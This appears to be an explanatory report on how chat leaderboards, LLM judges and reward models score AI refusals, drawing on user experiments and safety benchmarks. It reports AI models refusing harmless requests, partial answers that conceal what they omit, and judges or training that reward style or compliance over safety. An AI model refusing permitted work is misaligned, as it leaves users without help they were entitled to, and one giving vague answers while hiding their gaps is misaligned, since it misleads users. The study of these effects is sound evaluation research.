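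Developers also use LLM judges to reward models during training. Pasch warns of a feedback loop in which judges reward ethical refusals, new models learn to refuse more, and the same kind of judge then scores those models highly. The simplest version of this loop is unlikely, because refusing still lowered the win rate with both judges in the regressions. The loop is more plausible with a judge like Claude 3 Opus, or with training data that contains many harmful prompts, where the refusal often wins.

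## Do people prefer compliance in controlled experiments too?

People also prefer full answers to refusals in controlled experiments, at least when the request looks harmless. Partial compliance closes about 60% of the satisfaction gap between a bare refusal and a full answer, while explaining the refusal closes about 20%. These experiments hardly cover clearly dangerous requests, but the little evidence on those suggests people often want a refusal.

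Arena votes can't isolate the effect of refusing, because most refusals come from certain models and follow certain kinds of request. Pasch's regressions adjust for some of these differences. An experiment can remove them by showing people different responses to the same request.

### One question, five responses

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment in which 480 people in the United States each rated eight responses. They recruited them through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. (The first author isn't the Zheng who led the work on MT-Bench.)

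The experiment used 20 questions on dangerous or sensitive topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. Each question had neutral wording and came with two possible motives. For example, a question about how to prevent network intrusions could come from an IT specialist protecting a company or from a hacker trying to get around its defences. GPT-4o drafted the material, and the researchers kept a question only if at least five of six annotators agreed on which motive was harmless and which was malicious.

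GPT-4o then wrote five responses to each question:

- Full compliance answers the question completely.
- Partial compliance gives general information without specifics and doesn't admit to holding anything back.
- An explained refusal declines and gives a reason.
- A redirection declines and offers related information.
- A direct refusal declines and gives no reason.

Each participant used four chatbots, one per subject area, and asked each one two questions. Before each question, they read the motive they were supposed to have. One question got a full answer, and the other got one of the four more restrained responses. Some participants received the restrained response whenever their motive was malicious, and the rest whenever it was harmless. The researchers rotated the responses across subject areas, so neither the choice of model nor the kind of request can explain the differences in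 ratings.

The average ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 7, come from adding up the published regression coefficients.

| Response | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Would use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.4 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.0 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Explained refusal | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
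| Redirection | 2.6 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

Full compliance did best on every measure, including ethical appropriateness, even though participants were told to consider potential harms in light of their motive when rating it.

Explaining a refusal improved some ratings much more than others. It closed 58% of the gap between a direct refusal and a full answer in transparency and 39% in ethical appropriateness, but only 22% in satisfaction.

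### How much the motive mattered

Zheng, Hu and colleagues conclude that the user's motive has a negligible effect. In their regression on ethical appropriateness, the type of response explained about 22% of the variation in ratings, and the motive explained 0.04%.

This average effect is tiny because two larger effects cancel out. A malicious motive lowered ratings of full answers and raised ratings of refusals. The averages below combine the coefficients from another of their regressions and assume groups of equal size.

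| Response | Satisfaction: harmless motive | Satisfaction: malicious motive | Appropriateness: harmless motive | Appropriateness: malicious motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

Participants rated a full answer about 3.0 points more appropriate than a direct refusal when the motive was harmless, and 1.7 points more appropriate when it was malicious. The motive affected their ratings, but much less than the type of response did.

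This differs from the paper's conclusion that people with malicious motives react more negatively to refusals. That conclusion relies on the regression's interaction terms, which are hard to interpret here. Motive and response type together determine each participant's group, so the regression can't separate the interaction from the effect of the group. The sums in the table don't have this problem, and they reproduce the published overall averages.

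Even participants with a malicious motive rated the full answer as the most appropriate response, possibly because the questions were mild. One asks how vaccines work, and the malicious version of the user wants to write a speech claiming that vaccines are harmful. An accurate explanation would hardly help with that. The question also doesn't mention the speech, so a refusal would seem unreasonable whatever the user was planning.

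The participants were also playing a role, and the researchers couldn't check whether they stayed in it. Someone who briefly imagines being a blackmailer may still rate the chatbot as an ordinary customer would.

### What partial compliance leaves unsolved

Partial compliance was clearly the best of the restrained responses. It closed 59% of the satisfaction gap between a direct refusal and a full answer, 61% of the frustration gap and 74% of the gap in ethical appropriateness. It still left people 1.4 points less satisfied than a full answer did.

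Its good ratings may depend partly on concealment. The researchers told GPT-4o to make these responses vague and not to mention their limitations, so a user could mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one and act on it. Participants rated the responses right after reading them and never had to use the information, so they had little chance to discover what was missing. A more honest version would say what it leaves out and why. The experiment didn't include one, but it might get lower ratings because it would look more like a refusal.

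*OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a study of dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, warns against assuming that an answer is safe just because it is general. For some requests, naming the right general method gives a malicious user most of what they need.

Redirection beat direct refusal on every measure in the newer experiment, but it did much worse than an answer. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) had earlier compared brief, factual, diverting and opinionated refusals, first for technical limitations and then for policy restrictions. Participants found brief refusals the most frustrating and generally appreciated diverting ones, which are similar to redirection. The two results are compatible because the earlier study compared refusals only with one another.

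### Six reward models score the same responses

Developers often train chat models with a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response. Zheng, Hu and colleagues had five reward models score the five types of response, and also had GPT-4o judge them on a scale from −3 to 3. They used their full collection of 45 neutral questions and 440 harmful-looking requests from an existing test set, CASE-Bench. Each request appeared without a motive, with a harmless one and with a malicious one.

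The motive affected the reward models much more than it affected people. On the neutral questions, most of the models switched to preferring direct and explained refusals when the motive was malicious. Their rankings also differed on the CASE-Bench requests, where two models ranked full compliance first regardless of the motive and the others ranked it lower.

Reward models often ranked partial compliance lowest of the four restrained responses, although people liked it best. Several ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. An LLM judge with similar preferences could therefore rank a bare refusal above a response that users would find more satisfying.

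However, the reward models and the participants judged slightly different things. The request given to the reward models included the motive, so a malicious request was obvious and a refusal was easy to justify. Participants knew their own motive but had no sign that the chatbot did, and GPT-4o had written the responses from the neutral question alone. It also makes sense for reward models to penalize vague answers in general, since a vague answer to an ordinary question is usually a bad one.

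Zheng, Hu and colleagues think these preferences partly explain why chat models rarely use partial compliance. They tested nine chat models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the models used it less often than the other restrained responses. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the companies that built several of these models may have used very different reward models.

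### Refusals for lack of knowledge

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, from September 2026, reports an experiment on technical refusals, not refusals over possible harm. The 599 participants each saw 18 general-knowledge questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Each question came with a correct answer, a made-up answer or a refusal. The chatbot refused none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Some groups saw only a standard sentence saying the chatbot was unable to answer, while others also saw a reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information.

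Average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5 was about 3.8 for correct answers, 3.0 for made-up answers and 1.4 for refusals (estimated from the published differences). Participants rated the made-up answers 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones, so they often sensed that something was wrong, but they still preferred made-up answers to refusals.

| Refusals among the 18 responses | Satisfaction with unexplained refusals | Satisfaction with explained refusals |
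|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Explanations helped when participants saw two refusals, but with four the improvement was small and not statistically significant. Repetition may be why, since participants saw each explanation once with two refusals and twice with four. An explanation specific to the question might lose its effect more slowly, but the researchers kept the wording fixed. Even with only two refusals, explained refusals did much worse than made-up answers.

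Participants' overall evaluation of the chatbot, which covered qualities such as competence, trust and usefulness, didn't differ significantly between the groups. The exception was participants with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who rated the chatbot that never refused 0.4 points higher than the ones that did. Arena collects votes on single conversations, so a benchmark like it would capture the annoyance at each refusal but not the fairly stable opinion of the chatbot.

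One possible cause of the Arena result is that voters choose their own requests. This experiment also removes that cause, because the researchers chose the questions. Participants still disliked refusals.

These experiments don't explain why Arena voters are harsher on ethical refusals than on technical ones. Participants rated an unexplained technical refusal about 2.5 points less satisfying than a correct answer, a gap of 63% of the scale's range. In the experiment by Zheng, Hu and colleagues, the gap between a direct refusal and a full answer was 58% of the range. The comparison is rough because the participants and questions differed, but it shows no extra penalty for refusing because of possible harm.

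Technical refusals may do better on Arena partly because they often compete with made-up answers. The experiment offers some support for this, since technical refusals scored 2.5 points below correct answers but only about 1.8 points below made-up ones.

### Side-by-side ratings from OpenAI

Both experiments had people rate responses one at a time, whereas Arena's voters compare two. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, collected side-by-side ratings for OpenAI. They were testing safe completions, a training method that rewards a model for being as helpful as it safely can rather than for refusing correctly.

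Three to five people judged each pair of responses to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behavior, some harmless, some dual-use and some malicious. One set of comparisons used two models that had the same architecture and amount of safety training and differed only in the training method. The other compared two models OpenAI had released: o3, which was trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with safe completions.

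| Comparison | More helpful: safe-completion model / refusal-trained model | Response rated safe: safe-completion model / refusal-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | 53% / 30% | 90% / 87% |
| GPT-5 Thinking and o3 | 56% / 32% | 90% / 85% |

The remaining comparisons for helpfulness were ties. Without the ties, the safe-completion model won about 64% of the time in both sets. Reviewers also preferred it when they had to weigh helpfulness against the risk of enabling harm. OpenAI didn't show them its policy, so they judged safety for themselves.

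The matched pair is good evidence that people prefer a model with this training, but weaker evidence about how they judge a refusal against an answer, because the win rates mix very different comparisons. For example, Yuan and colleagues show o3 giving full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge, then refusing in one line when a slightly different wording made the request sound more suspicious. GPT-5 Thinking declined to give the details in response to the first wording, but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. For the first wording, a reviewer would compare a full answer with a restrained one. On other prompts, a reviewer would compare a bare refusal with a more helpful response. The overall win rate doesn't show whether reviewers disliked the dangerous answer, the bare refusal, or both.

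Yuan and colleagues also report the human ratings for all 2,000 prompts together. Separate results for the malicious prompts would show more clearly whether people still prefer the more helpful response when the request is plainly dangerous.

### Clearly dangerous requests

The strongest preference for refusals comes from a study of robots. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) gave 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, ten short stories in which someone gives a robot a clearly risky command. In one, a supervisor tells the robot to carry a crate heavier than its rated capacity. The robot either obeys, refuses and expresses concern for people's safety, or refuses and suggests a safer way to do the job.

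Participants' average trust on a scale from 1 to 7 was 2.8 when the robot obeyed, 6.1 when it expressed concern and 6.2 when it suggested an alternative. Refusing raised trust about as much as complying raised satisfaction in the chatbot experiment, where participants rated a full answer 3.5 points more satisfying than a direct refusal.

A crate that might fall on someone is a more immediate danger than most chatbot answers, though, and trust isn't the same as satisfaction. The study also didn't include a bare refusal. Participants were observers who didn't need the crate moved, so the study can't show whether they favored refusals because the command was dangerous or because someone else had given it.

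In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four chatbot answers to each of up to 20 prompts from a hypothetical user. They also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. In one prompt, the user wants to adopt a child from Guatemala using forged documents and bribes. The researchers condensed the highest-rated criteria into four: give no instructions for illegal acts, explain the legal risks and the harm to the child, don't present bribery as acceptable, and recommend an expert in Guatemalan adoption law.

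A one-line refusal would meet two of these four criteria, since it gives no instructions and doesn't endorse bribery. Full compliance would fail the most basic one. People therefore seem to want a refusal here, but with reasons and lawful help. Similarly, when a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued, participants on average rated compliance negatively, even if the advice stayed within the law.

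Hitzig and colleagues also used the criteria to score five versions of GPT-5. An internal "helpful-only" version, which complies with potentially harmful requests more often, scored lowest. This goes against the idea that people always prefer the more compliant model. However, the prompts cover many subjects besides dangerous requests, so differences in its answers on other subjects could have contributed. The criteria also predict individual preferences only moderately well. In a follow-up study, participants preferred the higher-scoring answer just over 60% of the time.

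People may be less willing to accept refusals of sexual or political requests. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which describes the original survey, participants' rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's published rules. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. OpenAI notes that participants judged each answer in isolation, for example rating erotica without considering child protection. Arena's voters face the same limitation.

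## What does a model's score reveal about its safety?

A model's score reveals very little about its safety. Refusing many harmless requests can lower the score noticeably, but carrying out harmful ones hardly lowers it and may raise it. The most direct test so far, by Feuer and colleagues, found that some kinds of training raise a model's Arena-Hard score while its results on safety tests get worse.

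### What refusals cost

A model's win rate is an average over the prompts it answers and the prompts it refuses. If it refuses a share $r$ of prompts, its win rate is

$$W = (1-r)\,w_{\text{answer}} + r\,w_{\text{refuse}}$$

where $w_{\text{answer}}$ is its win rate when it answers and $w_{\text{refuse}}$ its win rate when it refuses. Refusing therefore costs $r \times (w_{\text{answer}} - w_{\text{refuse}})$.

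Ethical refusals won about 14% of decisive comparisons (those that didn't end in a tie) in the Arena votes that Pasch analyzed. At that rate, a model that wins 50% of decisive comparisons when it answers would have an overall win rate of 48.9% if it refused 3% of prompts, which would lower its Arena rating by about 8 points. If it refused 10%, its win rate would be 46.4% and its rating would be about 25 points lower. The effect is larger for a stronger model. Refusing 10% of prompts would lower the win rate of a model that wins 70% when it answers by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the model that wins 50%.

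Arena's margins of error are about as large as the smaller of these effects. LLM Reference's page on Chatbot Arena put the top model in late October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 1,527.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 points either way, based on 4,403 votes. An 8-point loss could easily go unnoticed. A 25-point loss would show up, but you couldn't tell from the rating that refusals had caused it.

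The effect of harmful compliance is even harder to see. Suppose 3% of prompts are harmful, the share that Arena's moderation classifier flagged in its early data. Pasch's figures imply that refusals won about 20% of decisive comparisons on flagged prompts and 11% on unflagged ones. Here is how four models would score if each won half of the comparisons in which it answered:

| Model's behavior | Prompts refused | Win rate | Change in rating |
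|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything, including harmful requests | 0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Refuses every harmful request and nothing else | 3% | 49.1% | −6 |
| Answers every harmful request and refuses as many harmless ones | 3% | 48.8% | −8 |
| Refuses every harmful request and many harmless ones | 10% | 46.4% | −25 |

The model that never refuses ranks first. The model with perfect judgment scores only 2 points higher than the one that gets every harmful request wrong. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so Arena would need nearly 400,000 votes per model to reduce Gemini's margin from 9 points to 1. Even then, a 2-point gap could have many causes other than how the models handle harmful requests.

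The three fixed prompt sets are even less sensitive because they contain so few harmful requests. A single instruction can change a model's AlpacaEval score by at most 0.12 percentage points. A single prompt, such as the question about stealing a password from a Linux command line, can change its Arena-Hard score by at most 0.2 points. On MT-Bench, a grade of 1 instead of 9 for one turn lowers the average by 0.05.

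A few unnecessary refusals also have little effect on these benchmark scores. A model that scores 50% against the baseline would drop one percentage point if it refused about 16 AlpacaEval instructions or 10 Arena-Hard prompts and lost all of those comparisons. Feuer and colleagues note that Arena-Hard's confidence intervals can be as wide as 4% for scores near 50%, so a developer might not notice ten refusals, though fifty would be hard to miss.

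### Models known for refusing

Llama 2 Chat, an open model that Meta released in July 2023, and Claude 2.1, which Anthropic released that November, both had a reputation for refusing harmless requests. Those refusals may have affected their Arena ranks, but so may differences from their rivals in knowledge, coding and writing. There don't seem to be any published refusal rates on Arena prompts that would separate these causes.

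Zeng and colleagues' analysis gives a clearer example, in which Alpaca 13B outranked GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on a group of prompts that the stronger models had often refused. The formula shows why this reversal is unlikely on the whole leaderboard. If a strong model beats a weak one 80% of the time when it answers and 14% when it refuses, it must refuse about 45% of prompts for the two to be level. A refusal rate that high could occur in a group full of toxic requests, but not in Arena's ordinary mix.

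A model can also refuse fairly often and still score very well. Claude 3 Opus did so in early 2024, when it tied for first place on Arena with two versions of GPT-4. Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* lists Claude at 1,253 points and the GPT-4 versions at 1,251 and 1,248. If Claude refused 10% of prompts and won 14% of the comparisons in which it refused, it needed to win 54% of the rest to match a rival that didn't refuse. If it refused 20%, it needed to win 59%. Both win rates seem achievable for a very good model.

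By August 2024, newer models had overtaken Claude 3 Opus, and LMSYS was asking why the Claude models ranked lower than people's experience with them suggested. Refusals may be part of the reason, but they are probably not the main one. Claude 3 Opus ranked 14th on Arena's hard prompts, which are mostly technical and probably provoke few refusals, and that was only slightly better than its overall rank of 16th.

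Style seems to have mattered more than refusals. When LMSYS controlled for length and formatting, Claude 3 Opus rose seven places on hard prompts and six overall. If Claude refused few hard prompts, refusals can't explain much of its rise there, so voters were probably marking it down for plain, short answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits the refusal explanation better, since it ranked 6th overall and 2nd on hard prompts, but it was also very good at coding, which could explain the difference.

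Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points when Movva and colleagues reversed votes on refusals. This effect seems much larger partly because reversing a vote turns a loss into a win, which is a bigger change than removing the loss. If reversing votes raised the win rate of refusals from 14% to 86%, a model that started at a 50% win rate overall would have to refuse in about 22% of its comparisons to gain 112 points. That rate is high but possible, since their refusal feature was active in 16% of the comparisons they analyzed.

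### Arena's ranking without refusals

Arena once had a leaderboard category called "Exclude Refusal", which could have directly measured how much refusals lowered each model's score. *Chatbot Arena Categories*, by Li, Chiang and colleagues, explains that the category left out every comparison in which at least one model refused. The site detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't assist".

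The category probably appeared between April 2024, when the leaderboard's menu didn't include it, and that autumn, when the newest models in the post came out. It is less clear whether or when it ended. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* has no entry about it for July to September 2025, and Arena's FAQ from 2026 mentions style control but no ranking without refusals.

This category estimates $w_{\text{answer}}$ in the formula. A model that refuses 10% of prompts would rise from 46.4% to 50%, so the gap between its two ratings would show that refusals had lowered its rating by about 25 points. Li and colleagues don't report how ranks moved, but they found that the rankings for maths, coding, creative writing and other categories were fairly similar, so most models probably didn't move far. The exceptions would have been models that refused unusually often or almost never.

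A ranking that excludes refusals is even less informative about safety than the main ranking. If one model writes a phishing email and the other refuses, the ranking excludes that comparison, so harmful compliance can affect the ranking only when both models comply. It also excludes over-refusals, so a model could refuse half of all harmless prompts and still come first if its other answers were excellent.

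Keyword matching also makes a model's score depend on how it words its refusals. The site removes comparisons in which a model refuses with a stock phrase, most of which the model would have lost, but keeps those in which it declines in an unusual way, such as "I'd rather leave this one alone". The category therefore favors models that refuse in stock phrases, although Pasch's results suggest that users prefer longer refusals that engage with the request.

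A longer list of keywords would catch more refusals, but it would also catch more answers by mistake. Pasch's data contained more disclaimers (6,965) than refusals (5,857), and many of the disclaimers probably use the same phrases as refusals. Removing those disclaimers would discard comparisons in which the model did what the user asked.

LMArena has since introduced other filters that may indirectly affect how many refusals count toward its ranking. In July 2025, it began discarding most copies of very common prompts, which removed about 10% of votes. If visitors often reuse the same prompts to test a model's limits, this filter would also remove some refusals. In September 2025, it began removing requests for images that visitors had sent to the text leaderboard by mistake. Text-only models often have to decline these, so the ranking probably now includes fewer technical refusals. A filter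 can therefore change a model's rating even if the model refuses exactly the same requests.

### How judges weigh safety against style

Feuer and colleagues tested whether LLM judges take safety into account when the instructions mention it. In their rewritten Arena-Hard prompt, the judge compares the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, gives a short reason for each, and then chooses an overall winner. The prompt doesn't specify how much each criterion should count.

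Under the safety criterion, a model that can't answer fully without breaking the law or risking harm should respond only to the safe parts of the request. This favors partial compliance over both a full answer and a bare refusal. In the example of the locked front door, a judge who considers lock picking risky should prefer, on safety, the answer that suggests trying the back door and contacting the landlord. A bare refusal would presumably also count as safe but do badly on completeness.

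The models were mostly versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with different kinds of post-training. Feuer and colleagues also included the base model without post-training, a tiny older model and several GPT models. For each of four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), they calculated how closely the models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores.

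| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges reweight the criteria and give the most weight to style. The correlations alone don't establish this. A judge may first decide which answer is better, for whatever reason, and then favor that answer on style. Better models may also write better, in which case style would track the overall score even if the judge gave it little weight.

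The 0.727 correlation for safety can also be misleading. Most models had nearly identical safety scores, and a correlation doesn't reflect how large the differences are. If one model scores 50.1 on safety and another 50.3, that gap can still correspond to a large gap in the overall score. The correlation also varied more between judges for safety than for any other criterion.

In single verdicts, however, when GPT-4o did prefer one answer on safety, this had little to do with which answer it preferred on the other criteria. Feuer and colleagues ran a factor analysis, a method for finding which measurements rise and fall together, on 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments. Correctness, completeness and style moved together closely, as if they were mostly one measure of quality. Safety hardly moved with any other criterion, and the three factors explained only about 4% of its variation.

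### Altered answers

A second experiment gives stronger evidence about style, because it changed the answers themselves. Feuer and colleagues made four altered versions of every Arena-Hard answer from their best model. For three versions, they told GPT-4o mini to keep the facts but make the answer repetitive, as short as possible, or sarcastic. For the fourth, they changed one important fact in each answer themselves. GPT-4o mini then judged each version.

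| Change to every answer | Fall in score, relative to the original |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

Sarcasm reduced the score to almost nothing, while a factual error barely changed it. In one example, a guide to building a chatbot recommends formatting data consistently, and the altered version recommends the opposite. Following that advice would hurt a user more than sarcasm would. However, a judge could easily miss one wrong sentence in a long technical answer, whereas the sarcasm is on every line. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the judge detected the errors and gave them little weight.

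Shortening answers lowered the score by 63% even under the rewritten prompt, which lists conciseness as a virtue and includes an instruction not to favor longer answers. A one-line refusal is shorter than any of these answers, so the judge would probably mark it down heavily for brevity even if it did not penalize refusals as such.

According to the paper's abstract, LLM judges give more weight to style than to factuality or safety. This experiment supports only the claim about factuality, because none of the four versions was unsafe. Adding dangerous instructions to some answers would have tested the claim about safety.

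### Careless judges or harmless prompts?

Safety may have had so little effect on the overall scores because the judges give it little weight, or because Arena-Hard's prompts offer models almost no chance to be unsafe.

Suppose a judge always makes an unsafe answer lose, but only five of the 500 prompts could lead to one. Safety could then account for at most one percentage point of the difference between any two models' scores. The small Llama models in Feuer and colleagues' study scored from about 4 to 41 on Arena-Hard, so style could still track the overall score almost perfectly. We therefore can't tell from the study's correlations whether a judge is this strict about safety or ignores it.

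The lack of suitable prompts seems the more likely explanation. It explains the nearly identical safety scores and fits the earlier evidence that Arena-Hard consists mostly of technical problems. If almost every comparison is a tie on safety, the few other verdicts may be close to random, which would also explain the factor analysis. GPT-4o, one of the four judges, also preferred the refusal for most of the harmful prompts in *RewardBench*, so it can recognize harm when a request is obviously harmful.

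Judges' safety verdicts may not be very reliable even when they have a harmful answer to assess. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiment, GPT-4o usually rated a harmful answer as safer if it began with an apology.

Using different ordinary questions wouldn't reveal much more about safety. Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's questions with ones from non-technical forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking of models barely changed. This suggests that Arena-Hard measures something quite general about how a model writes. But history questions are about as harmless as programming questions, so the models again had few chances to be unsafe.

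They also found that letting the judge skip writing its own answer made very little difference, whereas changing its instructions or the baseline model mattered much more. A judge's own answer might still affect its verdict when the judge would refuse the request, but judges would rarely refuse Arena-Hard's prompts.

### Chat scores and safety scores side by side

Another approach is to measure safety separately and check whether it rises and falls with the chat score. Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench to do this. It combines 19 existing benchmarks, about 152,000 test items in total, into separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The items have reference answers, so the scores don't depend on a judge's preference between answers.

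They used it to compare three training datasets: Tulu, a broad mix of instructions; UltraChat, a collection of generated conversations; and Magpie, a set of instructions and answers generated by an existing chat model. They tested each model before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), a second stage of training that uses pairs of answers to teach a model to favor the better one.

| Training recipe | Arena-Hard | Safety | Instruction following | World knowledge |
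|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 25.5 |
| Tulu + DPO | 12.4 | 51.0 | 44.5 | 24.5 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 | 47.9 | 41.4 | 23.2 |
| UltraChat + DPO | 13.8 | 48.5 | 39.4 | 21.4 |
| Magpie | 18.0 | 43.9 | 36.6 | 23.6 |
| Magpie + DPO | 40.8 | 48.9 | 38.5 | 21.8 |

Magpie with DPO scored more than three times as high as Tulu with DPO on Arena-Hard, but the Tulu model did better on safety, instruction following and world knowledge. Someone who looked only at Arena-Hard would therefore choose the model that did worse on all three. Across all six models, the correlation between Arena-Hard and safety is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

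The chat and safety scores can rise together, though. Adding DPO raised both for all three datasets, and Magpie had the largest gain in each score. A developer who improves one recipe step by step might therefore see both scores rise and wrongly conclude that the chat score measures safety. The scores stop moving together when the developer switches to a different dataset.

It can also fail with a different training method. Feuer and colleagues started from the UltraChat model and tried five methods that, like DPO, learn from preferences between answers.

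| Method | Arena-Hard | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 47.9 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 43.1 |
| RDPO | 13.6 | 47.4 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 46.8 |
| IPO | 15.7 | 48.5 |

All five methods more than doubled the Arena-Hard score, but only IPO improved safety. ORPO raised the Arena-Hard score by 7.1 points but lowered the safety score by 4.8. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a model can score higher with an LLM judge while becoming less safe.

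The smaller differences may not mean much, because the two sets of results disagree. UltraChat without preference training scores 9.2 on Arena-Hard in the first set and 4.4 in the second. Its safety score with DPO is 48.5 in the first set and 46.8 in the second, so DPO seems to make the model slightly safer in the first and slightly less safe in the second. ORPO's drop is much larger than this discrepancy.

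The safety score also covers much more than how a model handles harmful requests. About 45% of the safety items come from BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes in its answers. Only 0.3% come from XSTest, which checks for over-refusal. The paper's description suggests that each benchmark counts in proportion to its size. If so, ORPO's lower score could mostly reflect biased answers, and a model could refuse far too many harmless requests without losing many points.

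SOS-Bench's safety items include WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. SOS-Bench counts wrong answers as safe, which makes sense for measuring what a model could teach a malicious user, but a model can do well by knowing little about biology, without recognizing a dangerous request. WMDP makes up only about 3% of the safety items, so it probably has little effect on the total.

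### What developers report

Many developers publish only the chat score. Feuer and colleagues list 19 papers on post-training from 2022 to 2024. Eight relied entirely on LLM judges in the main paper, so their readers had no separate safety result to check. The practice seems to have spread quickly, since only one of the eight papers from 2023 did this, compared with seven of the ten from 2024. The list isn't a random sample, but it includes several well-known methods.

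A change in a chat score also doesn't show which part of the training caused it. In the *Olmo 3* experiments, removing the safety prompts lowered the AlpacaEval score about as much as removing the instruction-following prompts. Someone who saw only the lower score couldn't tell which set had been removed, even though a model trained without the safety prompts could be much more dangerous than one trained without the instruction-following prompts.

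Chat scores can also improve because a model has stopped refusing harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* separates two parts of the example responses used in safety training: the refusal itself and the explanation of why the request is a problem. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and preserved safety. The resulting model should still decline to explain how to shoot someone, but it is more likely to help a user who asks where to shoot a good photo. It would probably score a few points higher on a chat benchmark because it answers more requests.

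A model that had become more willing to answer everything would gain those points too. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests while its chat scores stay the same or improve. To tell these two models apart, a developer needs to know at least how often each one answers harmless requests and how often it refuses harmful ones.

OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, scores models separately on harmless but sensitive prompts and on toxic ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes results for 26 models. In the public sample, each model gets 150 prompts from each set, and a program checks its responses for refusal phrases. A model that refuses everything would score 100% on the toxic set and 0% on the harmless one, and a model that never refuses would do the reverse. A win rate would mix these two failures with the quality of thousands of ordinary answers.

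## How should a chat benchmark score refusals?

No single score handles refusals well. The most informative approach is probably to keep the chat score as it is and separately report how often a model carries out harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Building refusals into a single score requires deciding which requests deserve a refusal and how much credit to give a good one. People disagree about both, and about whether refusals should lose comparisons in the first place.

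### Why refusals might deserve to lose

Many of the refusals that lose on Chatbot Arena seem to be mistakes. The moderation classifier did not flag 70% of the prompts behind the ethical refusals in Pasch's data. Someone who asks for a video game tip and gets a lecture on fairness has received no help, so a benchmark of helpfulness should give that response a low score.

Refusing more often doesn't necessarily make a model safer, either. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design, and the refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. To see whether the models refused the right prompts, they used Youden's J:

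$$J = \text{share of risky requests refused} - \text{share of harmless requests refused}$$

A model that refuses either everything or nothing has a J of 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at catching risky prompts, so its extra refusals must have been mostly of harmless ones.

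These results depend on which prompts count as risky. Weidener and colleagues sorted prompts by the protein and its source organism, not by the user's purpose. One of their riskiest prompts asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step toward an antidote. Some of the refusals that raise a model's J may therefore be over-refusals too.

Another argument for letting refusals lose is practical. If a refusal could easily win, a developer could raise a model's score by training it to refuse more, which is much easier than improving its answers. On this view, a chat benchmark should measure helpfulness and leave safety to a separate test, as Chiang and colleagues proposed for Chatbot Arena.

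### Why the penalty might mislead

Votes don't capture most of the harm from harmful compliance, because the people harmed don't vote. A reader who sees a model at the top of a leaderboard may still assume it is the best overall.

Expert voters don't fully solve this problem. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 26,804 votes by clinicians on 13 models' answers to medical questions. The clinicians also rated answers for harmlessness. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, got a failing grade in 18.0% of these ratings, compared with 7.2% for the second most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models didn't all face the same questions, though, so harder questions may explain part of the gap.

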